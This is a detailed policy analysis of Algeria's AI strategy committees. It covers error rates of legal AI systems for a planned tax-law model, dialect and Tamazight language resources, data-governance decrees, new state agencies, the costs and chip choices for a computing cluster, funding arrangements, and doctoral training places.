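No error rate for language models on Algerian tax law is public. The closest recent evidence comes from *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which tested eight legal question-answering systems, each combining one of two retrieval methods with one of four language models. The test had 168 questions in French on a civil code and 149 in English on the European Union's data protection law. An answer counted as wrong if the evidence did not support every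 claim in it.

By this measure, between 8.3% and 45.8% of answers on the civil code contained an error, depending on the system, and between 20.1% and 48.3% on the data protection law. The best system on the civil code used GPT-5 with keyword search. When the researchers switched GPT-5 to search by meaning, its error rate on that code rose from 8.3% to 22.0%. The same switch lowered the error rate of the weakest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 45.8% to 32.1%. The committee therefore has to test models and search methods in combination rather than choose them separately.

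Open-weight models had mixed results. Llama did badly, but Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, made errors in only 13.7% of its civil-code answers when it could search by meaning. Llama, Mixtral and GPT-5 are all old now. Current models would probably do better, though nobody has published the same test on them.

Das and colleagues also give a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. The broader rate includes those claims and others, so the stricter rate should never be higher. Yet for the best system on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6%, twice the broader one, and several other systems show the same problem. The two columns may be based on different comparisons. The figures still seem useful for showing the broad pattern, but not for judging small differences between systems.

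The test is also a little too easy for Algerian purposes, because only 3 of its 317 questions depended on a particular time or jurisdiction, while a large share of tax law questions would. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer errors than those written from a citizen's or a civil officer's, which is relevant to deciding who should use the model.

Models without retrieval can do worse, especially on obscure law. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 14.8% of references to laws were wrong, compared with 66.9% of references to court precedents. Algerian tax answers would rest mainly on laws, so the lower figure is more relevant. But for the Code of Criminal Procedure, the subject the models cited least, 41.4% of references were wrong, and Algerian tax law is presumably even rarer in most models'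 training data. Errors fell in the runs labelled as including the law, which suggests retrieval could help.

Newer models may not solve the problem on their own. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. It may have risen partly because the newer models cited more cases, and more obscure ones. The models worked without retrieval and cited American cases, so these figures do not apply to Algeria.

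Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch bad citations. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false. An automatic checker could still help the committee sort answers for review, but an official would have to check what it flagged.

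An error rate of around 10% would be tolerable if inspectors used the tax model as a search aid, since they can read the cited article, but it would be bad for a public service. If 1,000 taxpayers a day asked a question, about 100 would get an answer containing an error, and most would have no way of knowing.

### Putting it into use and keeping it current

Tax officials would be the safest first users. They could use the system for some months, compare its answers with their own and report mistakes, while the directorate worked out how to handle taxpayers' privacy and who is liable for a wrong answer. Every answer should cite the articles it relies on, with their dates.

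The directorate recently had a difficult launch. According to Musa, many businesses whose local tax office has the Jibayatic system have had to file their returns online since January 2026. After the portal broke down in February, the administration had to extend some deadlines and accept returns at the tax office. An AI assistant will also need a fallback, and February is a bad month to introduce the assistant if the portal is busy then again.

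Staff also have to maintain the collection after delivery. When a finance law appears, they need to add it in both languages, put an end date on every article it replaces, and write new test questions for the changes. Then they should rerun the old questions, because a correction in one place can break a search that used to work. Decrees and instructions need the same treatment all year round.

This is steady work for a few lawyers and engineers, and a temporary committee could easily leave it out of the project. The ministry has not said who will do it. If no one does, the model will become less accurate with each new rule after February 2027, and users may not notice for a while because its answers will sound as confident as before.

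### Algerian Arabic and Tamazight

The laws are in standard Arabic and French, but people in Algeria may not ask questions that way. Many speak Algerian Arabic, or Darja, mixed with French in everyday life. Others speak Tamazight, the Berber language, which is an official language alongside Arabic. This hardly matters if only officials use the tax model, but it matters a good deal if the model is for the public, especially for people who would rather speak than type.

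There are few language models for Algerian Arabic. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026), a study of how well models transfer what they learn from standard Arabic to the dialects, cites DziriBERT, which was made for the Algerian dialect. DziriBERT is an older type of model, suited to sorting texts, for instance by sentiment, and it cannot hold a conversation. It could help a tax service identify a message's topic, but another model would have to write the answer.

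*How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025) explains that Tunisian Arabic has no standard written form and that people write it in both Latin and Arabic script. The same is true of Algerian Arabic. One word can appear in half a dozen spellings, which makes keyword search much less useful.

Moroccan researchers have gone further, and an Algerian team could copy their methods. The developers of Jais 2 describe a set of 458,000 training examples for Moroccan Arabic. It combines existing datasets, multiple-choice questions made from Moroccan Wikipedia, tasks generated from social media posts and a large set of machine-translated English instructions. Another project used those examples to adapt Google's open Gemma models, which took dozens of GPU-days, according to *GemMaroc* (2025). *GemMaroc* argues that a smaller set of better examples can be enough. A university could afford either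 approach.

Tamazight is harder because there is much less text and speech to learn from. *Awal* (2025), a paper on a community project for Tamazight technology, notes that writers use three alphabets (Tifinagh, Latin and Arabic) and that the regional varieties differ considerably. Some large translation projects include the language, so developers can start from those.

*TutlAit v1* (2026) is a new collection of about 20.9 hours of Tamazight speech with Arabic transcriptions. Volunteers recorded it, and each speaker named a regional variety from choices that include Kabyle, spoken mainly in northern Algeria. But the project is Moroccan, and the collection is very small for training speech recognition. By comparison, Morocco's government plans to prepare 10,000 hours of Moroccan Arabic.

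A public tax service in Tamazight by February is therefore unrealistic. For Algerian Arabic, a reasonable first step would be for a model to rewrite the user's question in standard Arabic or French and ask the user to confirm it before searching the law. If users agreed, the developers could also keep the original questions as a record of how people ask about tax.

### Does Algeria need its own model?

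A tax assistant does not require a national language model, but the August roadmap aimed at sovereign models for the government in general. The main argument for them is control, because a state that depends on a foreign company's online service can lose access, face higher prices or have to send confidential files abroad. There is also a cultural argument, since foreign developers have little commercial reason to care about Kabyle or Algerian tax forms. People who build a model also learn skills they would not get from buying one.

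The main objections to building a new model are cost and quality. A model of modest size would probably be worse than one that anybody can download, and it would quickly become outdated. The money could instead pay for legal texts, recordings and staff, which would remain useful whichever model came next.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a position close to the second view in a brief on 22 November 2026, though it left room for national models. It said that countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *لجنة أممية: النماذج المتطورة ليست السبيل الوحيد لتعزيز قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The panel said the choice should start from the problem, the resources and the country's priorities. It wrote that narrower systems for particular tasks, or open-weight models adapted to local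 needs, can provide sovereign AI.

The panel also considered data and data management the most reusable investment, although they currently receive the least money. It said that developers can successfully adapt open language models at low cost, using rented computing and carefully chosen local data. A sensible design for the Algerian tax model would be very similar, except that Algeria says it already has the machines.

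An adapted model does not give a country complete control. The original developer chose the training data and usually does not publish it, so Algerian engineers could not fully explain or remove a bias they found. The developer could also stop releasing new versions openly. Algeria could keep using the old version but would fall behind. These are good reasons to keep the text collection and the tests separate from any one model, so that the committee can replace the model when a better one appears.

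Morocco is trying both partnership and national development. On 30 September 2026, its digital ministry and Mistral presented their first two joint products, according to Maroc.ma's *وزارة الانتقال الرقمي وMistral AI تطلقان حلولا للذكاء الاصطناعي تدعم الدارجة المغربية*. One identifies the Arabic dialect of a text, and the other transcribes spoken Moroccan Arabic, even when the speaker switches to French or English. The announcement calls this an open-source launch but also says the tools will be released soon, so they may not have been available that day.

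On 10 November Ahmed Rahhou, the Moroccan minister for AI and digital transition, announced a first open national language model, planned for 2027, and a general legal assistant, Alyaoum24 reported. The supporting programme to collect and clean Moroccan content covers about 300 million units of text. If these are tokens, training a model from scratch would take 50,000 times as much text, based on the illustrative figure of 15 trillion tokens. Morocco will therefore probably adapt an existing model too, or train mainly on text from elsewhere. The term "national model" can describe either approach, and a government has little reason to specify which one it is using.

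Morocco has disclosed more about its data than Algeria has, including counts of pages, documents and hours of speech. These are the Moroccan government's own figures for unfinished work, and they don't show that its legal assistant will be accurate. Algeria's project is narrower and has an earlier deadline, so it could produce a useful tax tool before Morocco has its national model. It wouldn't need a foreign partner or a model trained from scratch to do so.

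Language is a better reason for a larger Algerian effort. A private firm might build a tax assistant if the laws were available in good electronic form, but it would have little reason to record thousands of hours of Kabyle. Public money spent on open collections of Algerian Arabic and Tamazight would help every later project, including the AI models that Ouadah's ministry says it is developing. Training a national model from scratch could wait until those collections exist, because without them little about the model would be Algerian.

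## Data, computing capacity and funding

On 20 October the data and infrastructure committee presented the outline of a plan for governing public data and buying equipment. The financing committee presented its first estimates of the public money needed for that equipment and described its talks with companies about a joint fund. The ministry's statement in L'Expression contains no sums, no list of equipment and no sites.

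The financing committee cannot estimate the price of a computing centre until the data committee decides how many accelerators it wants and which building will house them, but the data committee needs some idea of the budget to decide this. The ministry mentioned public funding only for acquiring infrastructure, not for electricity, repairs or salaries. Over four years, these expenses can exceed half the purchase price of a small cluster.

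### How data governance works

Data governance is the set of rules and routines an administration uses to track what data it holds, who may use it and how reliable it is. It matters for AI because a model trained on bad records learns the mistakes in them.

Suppose researchers want to forecast how much irrigation water each district will need. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Inventory. Each ministry lists its databases, with their contents, owners and formats. The researchers can then see that one ministry has crop records and another has records of water deliveries.
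2. Classification. Officials label each dataset by sensitivity. Anyone could see the total water use of a district, but farmers' names and plots need protection.
3. Quality. Staff remove duplicates, flag gaps and convert everything to the same units and place names. Place names are a real difficulty in Algeria, which went from 48 provinces to 58 in 2019, so old and new records of the same village can have different province codes.
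4. Sharing. The ministries agree on what the researchers may receive, for what purpose and for how long. Their systems then exchange the records in an agreed format over a protected connection and log each transfer.
5. Storage. Someone keeps the combined dataset on secure machines, makes backups and deletes it when the permission ends.

The third step often takes the most work because officials collected the records for another purpose. A water delivery record, for example, may show the day a clerk entered it rather than the day of the delivery. That date is accurate enough for a yearly bill but would make a weekly forecast unreliable.

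Staff at Insee, France's national statistics office since 1946, still find administrative records laborious to use. They have to get access, understand the computer systems behind the records, check quality, resolve inconsistencies, convert variables and align classifications (Rivière, 2026, *Faire des statistiques à partir de données administratives*, Insee blog). Algerian ministries would probably need longer, since each has long kept its own systems and its own way of classifying data.

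Unusable data is a common reason national AI programmes fail, and the problem can go unnoticed until after the computers arrive. A small team can check a dataset in a few days by comparing 500 randomly chosen records with the original documents or meter readings. If 5% are wrong, the margin of error is about two percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the dataset is worth cleaning.

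### What the decrees require

Presidential Decree No. 25-320 of 30 December 2025 covers most of these steps. It set up a national framework for classifying and cataloguing data and exchanging it securely between administrations, according to CMS, an international law firm. MEA Tech Watch's *Algeria launches national framework to govern public data* (2026) gives the number as 25-350, but 25-320 is more likely because CMS lists a decree numbered 25-321 with the same date.

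AlgeriaTech's *From Fragmented Data to Sovereign Architecture* describes the obligations in more detail. Every public institution must classify its data under one national scheme and register its sources in a national catalogue, listing each source's owner and how to access it. Institutions then exchange data in standard formats over a secure network separate from the public internet. The High Commission for Digitalisation supervises the system and coordinates with the cybersecurity and personal data authorities.

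It is unclear which levels the classification scheme uses. AlgeriaTech's article lists four: public, internal, confidential and critical to national security. A second AlgeriaTech article lists a minimum of four: open, internal, restricted and confidential. The official scheme may not have been final when either article appeared, since the first includes finishing it among the next tasks. A dataset's label affects who may train an AI model on it.

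Prime Minister Ghrieb launched the national data governance framework on 9 February 2026 (Njoya, *Algeria Launches National Framework to Govern Public Data*, 2026). One of its aims was to develop AI (Horizons, *New national data system goes live*, 2026). At the ceremony, Benmouloud installed a national commission to monitor the framework, with representatives of every ministry (Algerian Radio, *Installation of National Commission Charged with Monitoring Implementation of National Data Governance*, 2026). This commission is separate from the five AI committees and was set up half a year before them.

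The February launch included the secure network, according to Horizons' *Ghrieb chairs national data governance system* (2026). But the network evidently did not connect everyone by the summer, because the president's July deadline was for linking the sectors through the National Data Centre, according to APS's *President Tebboune sets one-month deadline for cross-sectoral data linkage* (2026).

Three other rules affect what the data committee can plan:

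- Decree No. 26-07 of 7 January 2026 requires public institutions to set up cybersecurity units. AlgeriaTech adds that each unit reports to the head of the institution and not to its IT department.
- Public bodies that want to link personal files they hold for different purposes need prior authorisation from the data protection authority, according to CMS.
- A 2017 decision on cloud computing obliges hosting companies to build their infrastructure in Algeria and keep their customers' data there, CMS also notes.

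The government has not published detailed deadlines for Decree 25-320, according to AlgeriaTech. The site guesses 12 to 24 months, which would mean the end of 2026 at the earliest. Egypt took much longer over comparable rules, passing its data protection law in 2020 and issuing the regulations to apply it only in November 2025. Saudi Arabia's data office has set 77 controls and 191 specifications for public bodies to meet, which is far more detail than Algeria seems to have provided so far.

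The data and infrastructure committee could name perhaps ten datasets for the first projects and ask the national commission to have ministries catalogue and clean those before the rest. Otherwise, a ministry with hundreds of databases has little reason to start with the ones that AI researchers need. The committee would waste its time by drawing up a second catalogue, because the commission is already backed by a presidential decree and has a seat for every ministry.

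### The three state agencies

In November 2026, presidential decrees in issue 81 of the official gazette gave three other bodies the kind of legal basis that the five committees seem to lack: an agency for data centres, an agency for government software and an authority for electronic certification. All three come under the High Commission for Digitalisation, according to its statement of 27 November on allAfrica. Whitehead (2026) reported the news to international readers on 4 December in *Algeria Creates Three State Agencies to Build Data Centres, AI Software*.

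| Body | Decree | Main powers | Closest committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency for the development of data centres | 26-362 | Builds, runs, modernises and maintains the data centres that the High Commission entrusts to it, and related infrastructure, including for AI | Data and infrastructure |
| National agency for the development of information systems and digital solutions | 26-363 | Develops basic software, operating systems and AI systems | Large language models |
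| National Authority for Electronic Certification | 26-359 | Regulates, supervises and develops certification and other digital trust services | None |

The High Commission speaks of creating all three, but the certification authority is probably not new. The authority's decree sets out how it is organised and places it under the High Commission, and Algeria has had a law on electronic signatures since 2015. An electronic certificate ties a digital signature to a person or an institution, so the recipient of a file can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. AI projects could use this to confirm that a dataset or the text of a law came from the right office.

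The data-centre agency matters most to the committees. It must keep its centres available and secure, according to L'Expression's *Les centres de données et les systèmes d’informations confiés à 2 agences*. It is responsible only for centres that the High Commission entrusts to it, so a university computing centre would presumably not be included unless the higher education ministry handed it over. Two parts of the state can therefore now buy and run machines for AI, and no public text divides the work between them.

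A sensible division would have the agency house and operate the machines and the committee decide which researchers and start-ups get time on them. A data centre needs technicians on call day and night, which a committee that reports every few weeks cannot provide. However, the High Commission may care first about services for citizens and put a doctoral student's training run last whenever capacity is short. The committee could protect researchers by getting a fixed share of the hours in writing before it hands over any equipment.

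The software agency's work overlaps with that of the large language models committee and with the models that Ouadah's ministry is developing. The agency could also provide the permanent staff that the tax-law model will need after February 2027. The High Commission tied the agencies to its own digital transformation strategy, not to the AI strategy, so any such arrangement would still have to be negotiated. Neither allAfrica nor L'Expression mentions a budget, a director or an opening date for either agency.

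### The computing capacity Algeria has

Algeria has several new public data centres, but the reports on them omit the number of accelerators, which is the most important figure for AI.

| Site | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| National digital services centre, Algiers and Blida | President Tebboune opened it on 5 July 2026 | Two linked data centres that copy data to each other instantly, with 99.98% availability |
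| Five regional data centres | Njoya and MEA Tech Watch mentioned them in February 2026 | They host and protect public data |
| Data centre of the national AI school | Open | It belongs to the school that trains AI engineers |
| Equipment for the tax-law model | Available, according to the ministry | Type, number and location not published |
| High-performance computing centres in the August roadmap | Planned | No site or size published |

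The figures for Algiers and Blida come from a state news agency report on allAfrica. Availability of 99.98% allows about an hour and three quarters of downtime a year. Availability matters for a portal that issues birth certificates, but it does not measure computing power. It is unclear whether the five regional centres include the two in Algiers and Blida.

Middle East AI News' *Algeria launches national AI training programme* mentions the opening of the AI school's data centre. That may be the most useful site for the committees, because its users already know how to train models. A few dozen modern accelerators there would help Algerian research more than a much larger building full of ordinary servers.

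AI servers need more electricity and cooling than ordinary servers, so a data centre with free space may be unable to run them. A server with eight high-end accelerators draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as a full cabinet of ordinary servers in many data centres. The newest models draw more and often need liquid cooling. The operators of the Algiers and Blida centres would have to check how much electricity and cooling each cabinet can get before anyone orders accelerators.

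For the same reason, a useful inventory should list the number of accelerators, the model and memory of each, the speed of the network between machines, and the share of time the machines are in use. Thirty-two accelerators spread over eight universities cannot efficiently train one large model together, as they could in one room with a fast network, but each university could still fine-tune small models.

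### Buying, renting or sharing

The committee can buy machines, rent time on someone else's, or persuade institutions to share what they have.

Buying accelerators gives the state control over confidential data and guaranteed access to computing capacity. It suits work that continues all year, such as running an AI assistant for tax offices. But the state has to decide how much capacity to buy years ahead, and accelerators lose much of their value within four or five years as faster ones appear.

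Renting computing capacity suits short jobs, such as a single training run. Users pay only for the hours they use and can move to newer chips. Algeria's hosting rules and exchange controls complicate renting from foreign companies, and confidential records should not leave the country without a very good reason. Public legal texts are already open to anyone, so a team could fine-tune a model on tax codes abroad and bring it back to Algeria, though the government might dislike the symbolism.

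Sharing existing machines costs the least but requires the most agreement among institutions. Universities could connect their machines to a shared queue, where a program called a scheduler assigns each job to the next free accelerators. Institutions often resist because they fear waiting for equipment they paid for. A common solution is to let others use a machine when it is idle and stop their jobs when the owner needs it.

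The committee could combine these options by opening the AI school's machines to other users now, renting capacity for a few months to measure demand, and then buying a cluster sized to meet that demand.

### What a small cluster costs

The financing committee's estimates are not public, so this example uses round figures for illustration. It assumes 64 high-end accelerators in eight servers, installed in an existing building. Prices vary a good deal with the model, the supplier and import costs.

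| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 8 at $300,000 each | $2.4 million |
| Network and storage | A quarter of the server price | $0.6 million |
| Power, cooling, installation and spare parts | Existing building | $0.4 million |
| **Total purchase** | | **$3.4 million** |
| Support and repairs | Per year | $250,000 |
| Staff | Five engineers at $30,000 a year | $150,000 |
| Electricity | 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a year at 5 cents | $60,000 |
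| **Total running cost** | Per year | **$460,000** |

The electricity figure is based on an assumed draw of 90 kilowatts for the equipment, plus half as much again for cooling and losses. The total is 135 kilowatts, or about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use.

Over four years the cluster costs $3.4 million + 4 × $0.46 million = $5.24 million. The cost of each hour of useful work depends on how busy the machines are:

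cost per used hour = total cost ÷ (accelerators × hours × share of time in use)

Sixty-four accelerators provide about 2.24 million hours in four years.

| Share of time in use | Cost per accelerator-hour used |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2.34 |
| 80% | $2.92 |
| 50% | $4.67 |
| 20% | $11.68 |

If a cloud company charged $3 an hour for a similar accelerator, buying would be cheaper only if the cluster was busy more than about 78% of the time. Few new university clusters are that busy in their first year. If each server cost $450,000, buying would barely match the $3 rental price even with the cluster in constant use. Control and confidentiality are therefore stronger reasons to buy, and the committee should not rely on savings to justify the purchase.

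Renting all 64 accelerators for three months at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000, an eighth of the purchase price. That would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether Algerian researchers and start-ups have enough work to keep them in use.

A cluster of this size could support a lot of fine-tuning, but by the same rule of thumb as for the tax model, it would need almost eleven months to train the illustrative 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, even if nobody else used it. A national model would therefore need several times as much equipment as a good shared research service, so the financing committee's estimate depends heavily on which one the government wants.

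### Idle machines

Expensive computers sit idle when servers arrive before the electrical work is finished, when nobody has budgeted for a support contract, or when the only engineer who understands the system leaves for a better salary abroad. Research groups also reserve machines they do not need because they worry that they won't get them later.

In the example above, if the machines have a useful life of four years, each month between delivery and first use wastes about $71,000 of the purchase price. The buyer can reduce this risk by ordering the servers only once the room is ready, and by withholding part of the payment until the whole cluster has trained a model for several days without failing.

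After that, the operators mainly need good rules for the queue. Unused reservations should expire, and a group that wants a large block of hours should first show that its code works on one accelerator. The financing committee could use monthly usage figures to decide whether to buy more accelerators. Low use may reflect weak demand, but it may also mean that researchers lack usable data, in which case funding data cleaning would do more good than buying accelerators.

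### Nvidia or Huawei

The American company Nvidia makes the most widely used accelerators, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a rival series called Ascend. For a small team, the software matters more than a chip's top speed. Most published AI code works on Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei has its own platform, CANN, and an adapter for PyTorch, the toolkit that most researchers use.

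Popular models usually run on Ascend chips, though some need extra work. Less common code can fail in ways that few engineers outside China know how to fix, so a university that bought Ascend chips might spend part of any saving on adapting software. But Huawei can supply servers, networking and support together, and a future change in US policy would be less likely to interrupt its deliveries.

US export rules have been fairly mild for Algeria. Under its October 2023 rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to certain groups of countries, which include China, Egypt and neighbouring Libya but not Algeria. A buyer in Algeria could still need a licence if its parent company were headquartered in China.

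In January 2025 the bureau issued a broader rule that would have limited sales to most of the world, including Algeria. It exempted small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 high-end accelerators a year, so a cluster of 64 would have qualified. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

The United States changes its policy on AI chips so often that those rules may have changed by the time an order is placed in 2027. The committee should ask the supplier to confirm in writing whether the shipment needs a licence, and should pay most of the price only on delivery. It should also ask whether the rules limit who can use the chips, because a centre that sold computing time to foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, could face American restrictions that a centre for Algerian students would not.

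Buying Huawei chips also carries a risk under US export rules. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Ascend chips could break those rules, because it presumed the chips had been made with American technology without permission. The United States would find it hard to enforce this against a university in Algiers, but an Algerian bank or energy company with business in America might refuse to put money into a fund that buys those chips.

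For a first shared cluster, Nvidia is probably the better choice if the licence position is clear when the committee orders. Buying half from each company would reduce dependence on either but split a small cluster into two smaller ones with different software. The committee could settle much of the argument by having both suppliers fine-tune the same model on the same Algerian texts, then comparing the time, the price and the number of problems its engineers had to fix.

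### Public money

So far, only one source of AI funding has a clear public figure. Middle East AI News reported that Algérie Télécom, the state telephone company, created an $11 million fund for AI start-ups. That is about twice the four-year cost of the illustrative cluster, but nothing suggests that the committees can draw on the fund for public machines.

The financing committee's estimates are a first step towards a budget. In October the ministry did not link them to the 2027 finance bill, which parliament still had to pass in early December. If that law did not include the money, the government would have to move funds from another budget line, amend the budget during the year or wait for the 2028 budget.

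Readers may also miss some of the AI spending in the finance law. Accelerators could appear under university research, equipment for the High Commission or the budget of the new data-centre agency, where a search for "artificial intelligence" would not find them. The financing committee could prevent this by publishing a short table of its estimates with the budget line for each.

Algeria's budget law separates commitment authorisations, which limit the total value of the contracts a ministry may sign, from payment credits, which limit what it may pay out in a given year. This distinction helps explain how governments can promise money and not spend it. For the illustrative cluster, a ministry might get a commitment authorisation of $3.4 million in 2027 but payment credits of $1 million that year and the rest in 2028.

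Spending can then be delayed if officials take months to write the specification, a losing bidder appeals, or the supplier cannot get a licence. With AI equipment, delay also changes what the money should buy, because a specification written in early 2027 may name a chip that its maker has replaced by the time the contract is ready. It is better to specify results, such as the time needed to train a given model, than to name a chip.

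According to AlgeriaTech, the High Commission concluded that an earlier digital programme, e-Algérie 2013, met only half its objectives because it lacked central coordination. The multisectoral meeting mainly provides that coordination, but it cannot speed up a tender inside another ministry.

### A joint fund with companies

Before the joint fund can start, the companies and the financing committee have to settle who pays, who decides and what the money is for.

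Companies can contribute cash, staff, data or time on their own machines, and the partners need a way to value each. They also have to decide whether companies pay once or every year, since a single payment would buy a cluster but not cover its running costs. If most of the companies are state-owned, as Algérie Télécom is, the fund would mainly move public money from one place to another. That could still be useful, because a state company can sometimes buy equipment faster than a ministry, but it would not show that private firms see value in the work.

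How much control companies have should depend on what they expect in return for their money. A firm that gets computing hours is a customer, so a contract would suit it better than a board seat, but a firm that gets no direct benefit will want a say in which projects are funded. Contributors might then vote for their own projects. To limit this risk, a panel of outside experts could rank the applications without knowing who had contributed, and the board could set only the total amount for each field.

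A joint fund should pay for projects that companies would not fund by themselves. An energy company has good reason to fund a model that predicts when its own pumps will fail, but little reason to pay for open speech recordings. Shared datasets, test sets and computing time for students are therefore better uses of the fund than a product for one contributor.

The partners also need to agree on who owns the results. Suppose a fund and a start-up each pay half the cost of a crop-disease model. The start-up will want to sell the model, while the agriculture ministry will expect to use it for free. One fair compromise would let the start-up keep the commercial rights and give the ministry a permanent licence for public services. Any data the fund paid for would be opened to others after a year or two.

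A small first round would test these rules. With $2 million, for instance, the fund could spend $400,000 on three months of rented computing, $600,000 on cleaning and publishing four or five datasets, and $1 million on ten projects of $100,000 each. If the partners could not agree on how to divide that amount, they would be very unlikely to succeed in running a national computing centre together.

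## Training doctoral students and researchers

At the October meeting the doctorate committee presented a plan for a national doctoral school covering every field related to AI. It also proposed thematic schools for priority sectors, including health, energy, water, transport, agriculture and public administration, according to the ministry's statement in L'Expression. A doctoral school here is a programme in which several institutions admit and train PhD students together.

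The first step is a competition for 102 places, which the national computing schools in Algiers, Béjaïa and Sidi Bel Abbès will share.

There may be a second training committee. Fassi reported that on 1 December Ali Choukri, the ministry's director-general for teaching and training, told state radio that the strategy's committees included one for doctoral training and one for continuing training. The October list has only the doctoral committee. The ministry may have added another, or Choukri may have counted a subgroup. A working committee on continuing training would cover the short courses that the ministry promised in August.

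### Whether the competition has opened

The ministry said in October that it would announce the competition "soon". On 1 December Choukri was still talking about accrediting the three-school programme. Accreditation, the ministry's permission to admit doctoral students in a given year, comes before the entrance exam.

On 5 December, 1,574 candidates took part in a national doctoral competition in AI and virtual teaching systems at the Houari Boumediene University of Science and Technology (USTHB) in Algiers, according to Le Courrier d'Algérie's *USTHB : 1 574 candidats en lice pour le premier concours national* (2026). This was probably not the competition for the 102 places. Choukri listed a doctoral school in AI and virtual teaching systems separately, among the new schools for 2026-2027, and USTHB is not one of the three computing schools. The different subject also makes it unlikely that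 USTHB was hosting the competition for them. No report shows that applications for the 102 places had opened by then.

For one earlier competition, Université de Saida's *Announcement of a national competition for access to third-cycle training* cites a ministerial order of 19 February 2026, with a table of the accredited institutions and a schedule. In an earlier competition for another national school, according to Université de Souk Ahras' *Organization of a competitive examination for admission to the third cycle*, the ministry took applications on its online platform from 13 to 22 December 2025. It held the exams at five universities between 20 and 31 January, with the first less than six weeks after applications opened.

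At that speed, the three computing schools could open applications in January 2027 and hold the exam before March. This would not be unusually late, since the February order at Saida was for an academic year that had started the previous autumn.

### How 102 places compare with the supply of students

Algeria has 57,702 computing students, and 52 universities offer 74 master's programmes in AI, according to Middle East AI News. The 102 places amount to one for every 566 computing students, but most of these students cannot apply yet. The Béjaïa school (ESTIN) required a master's, a state engineering diploma or an equivalent five-year qualification for its own 2024-2025 doctoral competition (ESTIN, 2024).

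The turnout at USTHB is a better guide to demand. If as many people applied for the 102 places, there would be about 15 candidates for each, so the committee is unlikely to have trouble filling them.

The 102 places would be a big increase for the schools. ESTIN offered eight doctoral places in AI in 2024-2025, and would have 34 if the new places were split equally among the three schools. But the ministry has not said whether the schools will keep their own competitions. If they drop them, the gain will be smaller than 102.

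Other institutions admit doctoral students in AI. In 2026, Université de Tlemcen advertised four places in software engineering and AI. The national AI school at Sidi Abdellah, which is not part of the three-school programme, planned its own entrance competition for 9 July, according to Université de Tiaret's *Concours national d’accès à la formation doctorale*.

The July competitions at Sidi Abdellah reserved places for graduates of the AI school and the neighbouring mathematics school, on the minister's instructions. The notice calls the first cohort there an academic elite that should strengthen national research. The cohort was small, with 105 graduates from the AI school in June, according to ITWeb Africa, and 50 from the mathematics school, according to L'Expression's *L’Algérie a ses ingénieurs en IA*. Reserved places give these students a reason to stay in Algeria, although an open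 competition might have found stronger candidates elsewhere.

The usual written exam is a fairly crude way to choose researchers. At Tlemcen, candidates took one paper on algorithms and another on data analysis, databases and AI, which counted three times as much. Such papers can test knowledge of the subject, but they are less useful for judging whether a candidate can pick a good research question or keep going after a year of failed experiments. With 15 candidates per place, the schools could use the written exam to shortlist the best 200 or so for interviews about a research proposal.

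### What one intake could produce

An Algerian doctorate officially takes at least three years, and many students need longer. According to Fassi, the ministry has just given students with unfinished theses another one-year extension, until 31 December 2027. If the new students start in early 2027, the fastest would finish in 2030 and most in 2031 or 2032.

Some will give up and others will leave the country. The number of new researchers Algeria gains is:

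places × share who finish × share of those who stay

There are no published completion or emigration rates for Algerian doctoral students in AI, so the percentages below are assumptions.

| Case | Finish | Doctorates | Stay in Algeria | Researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 51 | 50% | 26 |
| Middle | 65% | 66 | 70% | 46 |
| High | 80% | 82 | 85% | 69 |

Very few of them would finish in time for the strategy's final year, so the doctoral school would mainly benefit the 2030s. If a fifth of those who finish do so by the end of 2030, the middle case gives 13 doctorates by then, and nine of the graduates would stay.

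Helping more students finish can be as useful as admitting more. In the middle case, raising the completion rate from 65% to 80% would add about 11 researchers. To add as many by creating new places, the schools would have to admit 24 more students in each intake.

### Places or supervisors first

The number of supervisors, who also have undergraduates to teach, could soon become the main limit on doctoral training. If the schools admit 102 students every year, each student stays four years and each supervisor takes four students, the first intake would need 26 supervisors. By the fourth intake, 408 students would need 102 supervisors, or 34 at each school.

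If there are too few supervisors, each will take on more students and see them less often. Nobody will then have time to stop weak topics in the first year. Students also need computing time. A school that admits 34 people without enough accelerators will push them towards topics they can study using only a laptop.

The argument for opening the places anyway is that they would train future supervisors. A student who starts in 2027 could be supervising others by the mid-2030s, and each year of delay postpones that. Algerian researchers abroad could co-supervise in the meantime, but someone on site would still have to check that students are turning up.

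The best compromise is probably to advertise only places that already have a named supervisor, a topic and a dataset. If the schools can find only 70 of these in the first year, they should admit 70 students and carry the other 32 places over. The ministry would have to announce a smaller intake, but it would probably get more doctorates for its money.

### One national school or several by sector

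Doctoral students in AI all need much the same initial training, including statistics, machine learning and experimental design. A single national school can teach all of them together, with the best teachers from each institution. It can also apply one admission standard and make it easier for students to change supervisors.

A school for a single sector is closer to the problems its students study. For example, a computing student writing a thesis on predicting leaks in a city's water network might have to test the method on a foreign dataset because no Algerian utility has agreed to share its records. At a school for water, the student would meet the engineers who have the records and know which sensors are faulty, but the school might have no one who could tell whether the model was any good.

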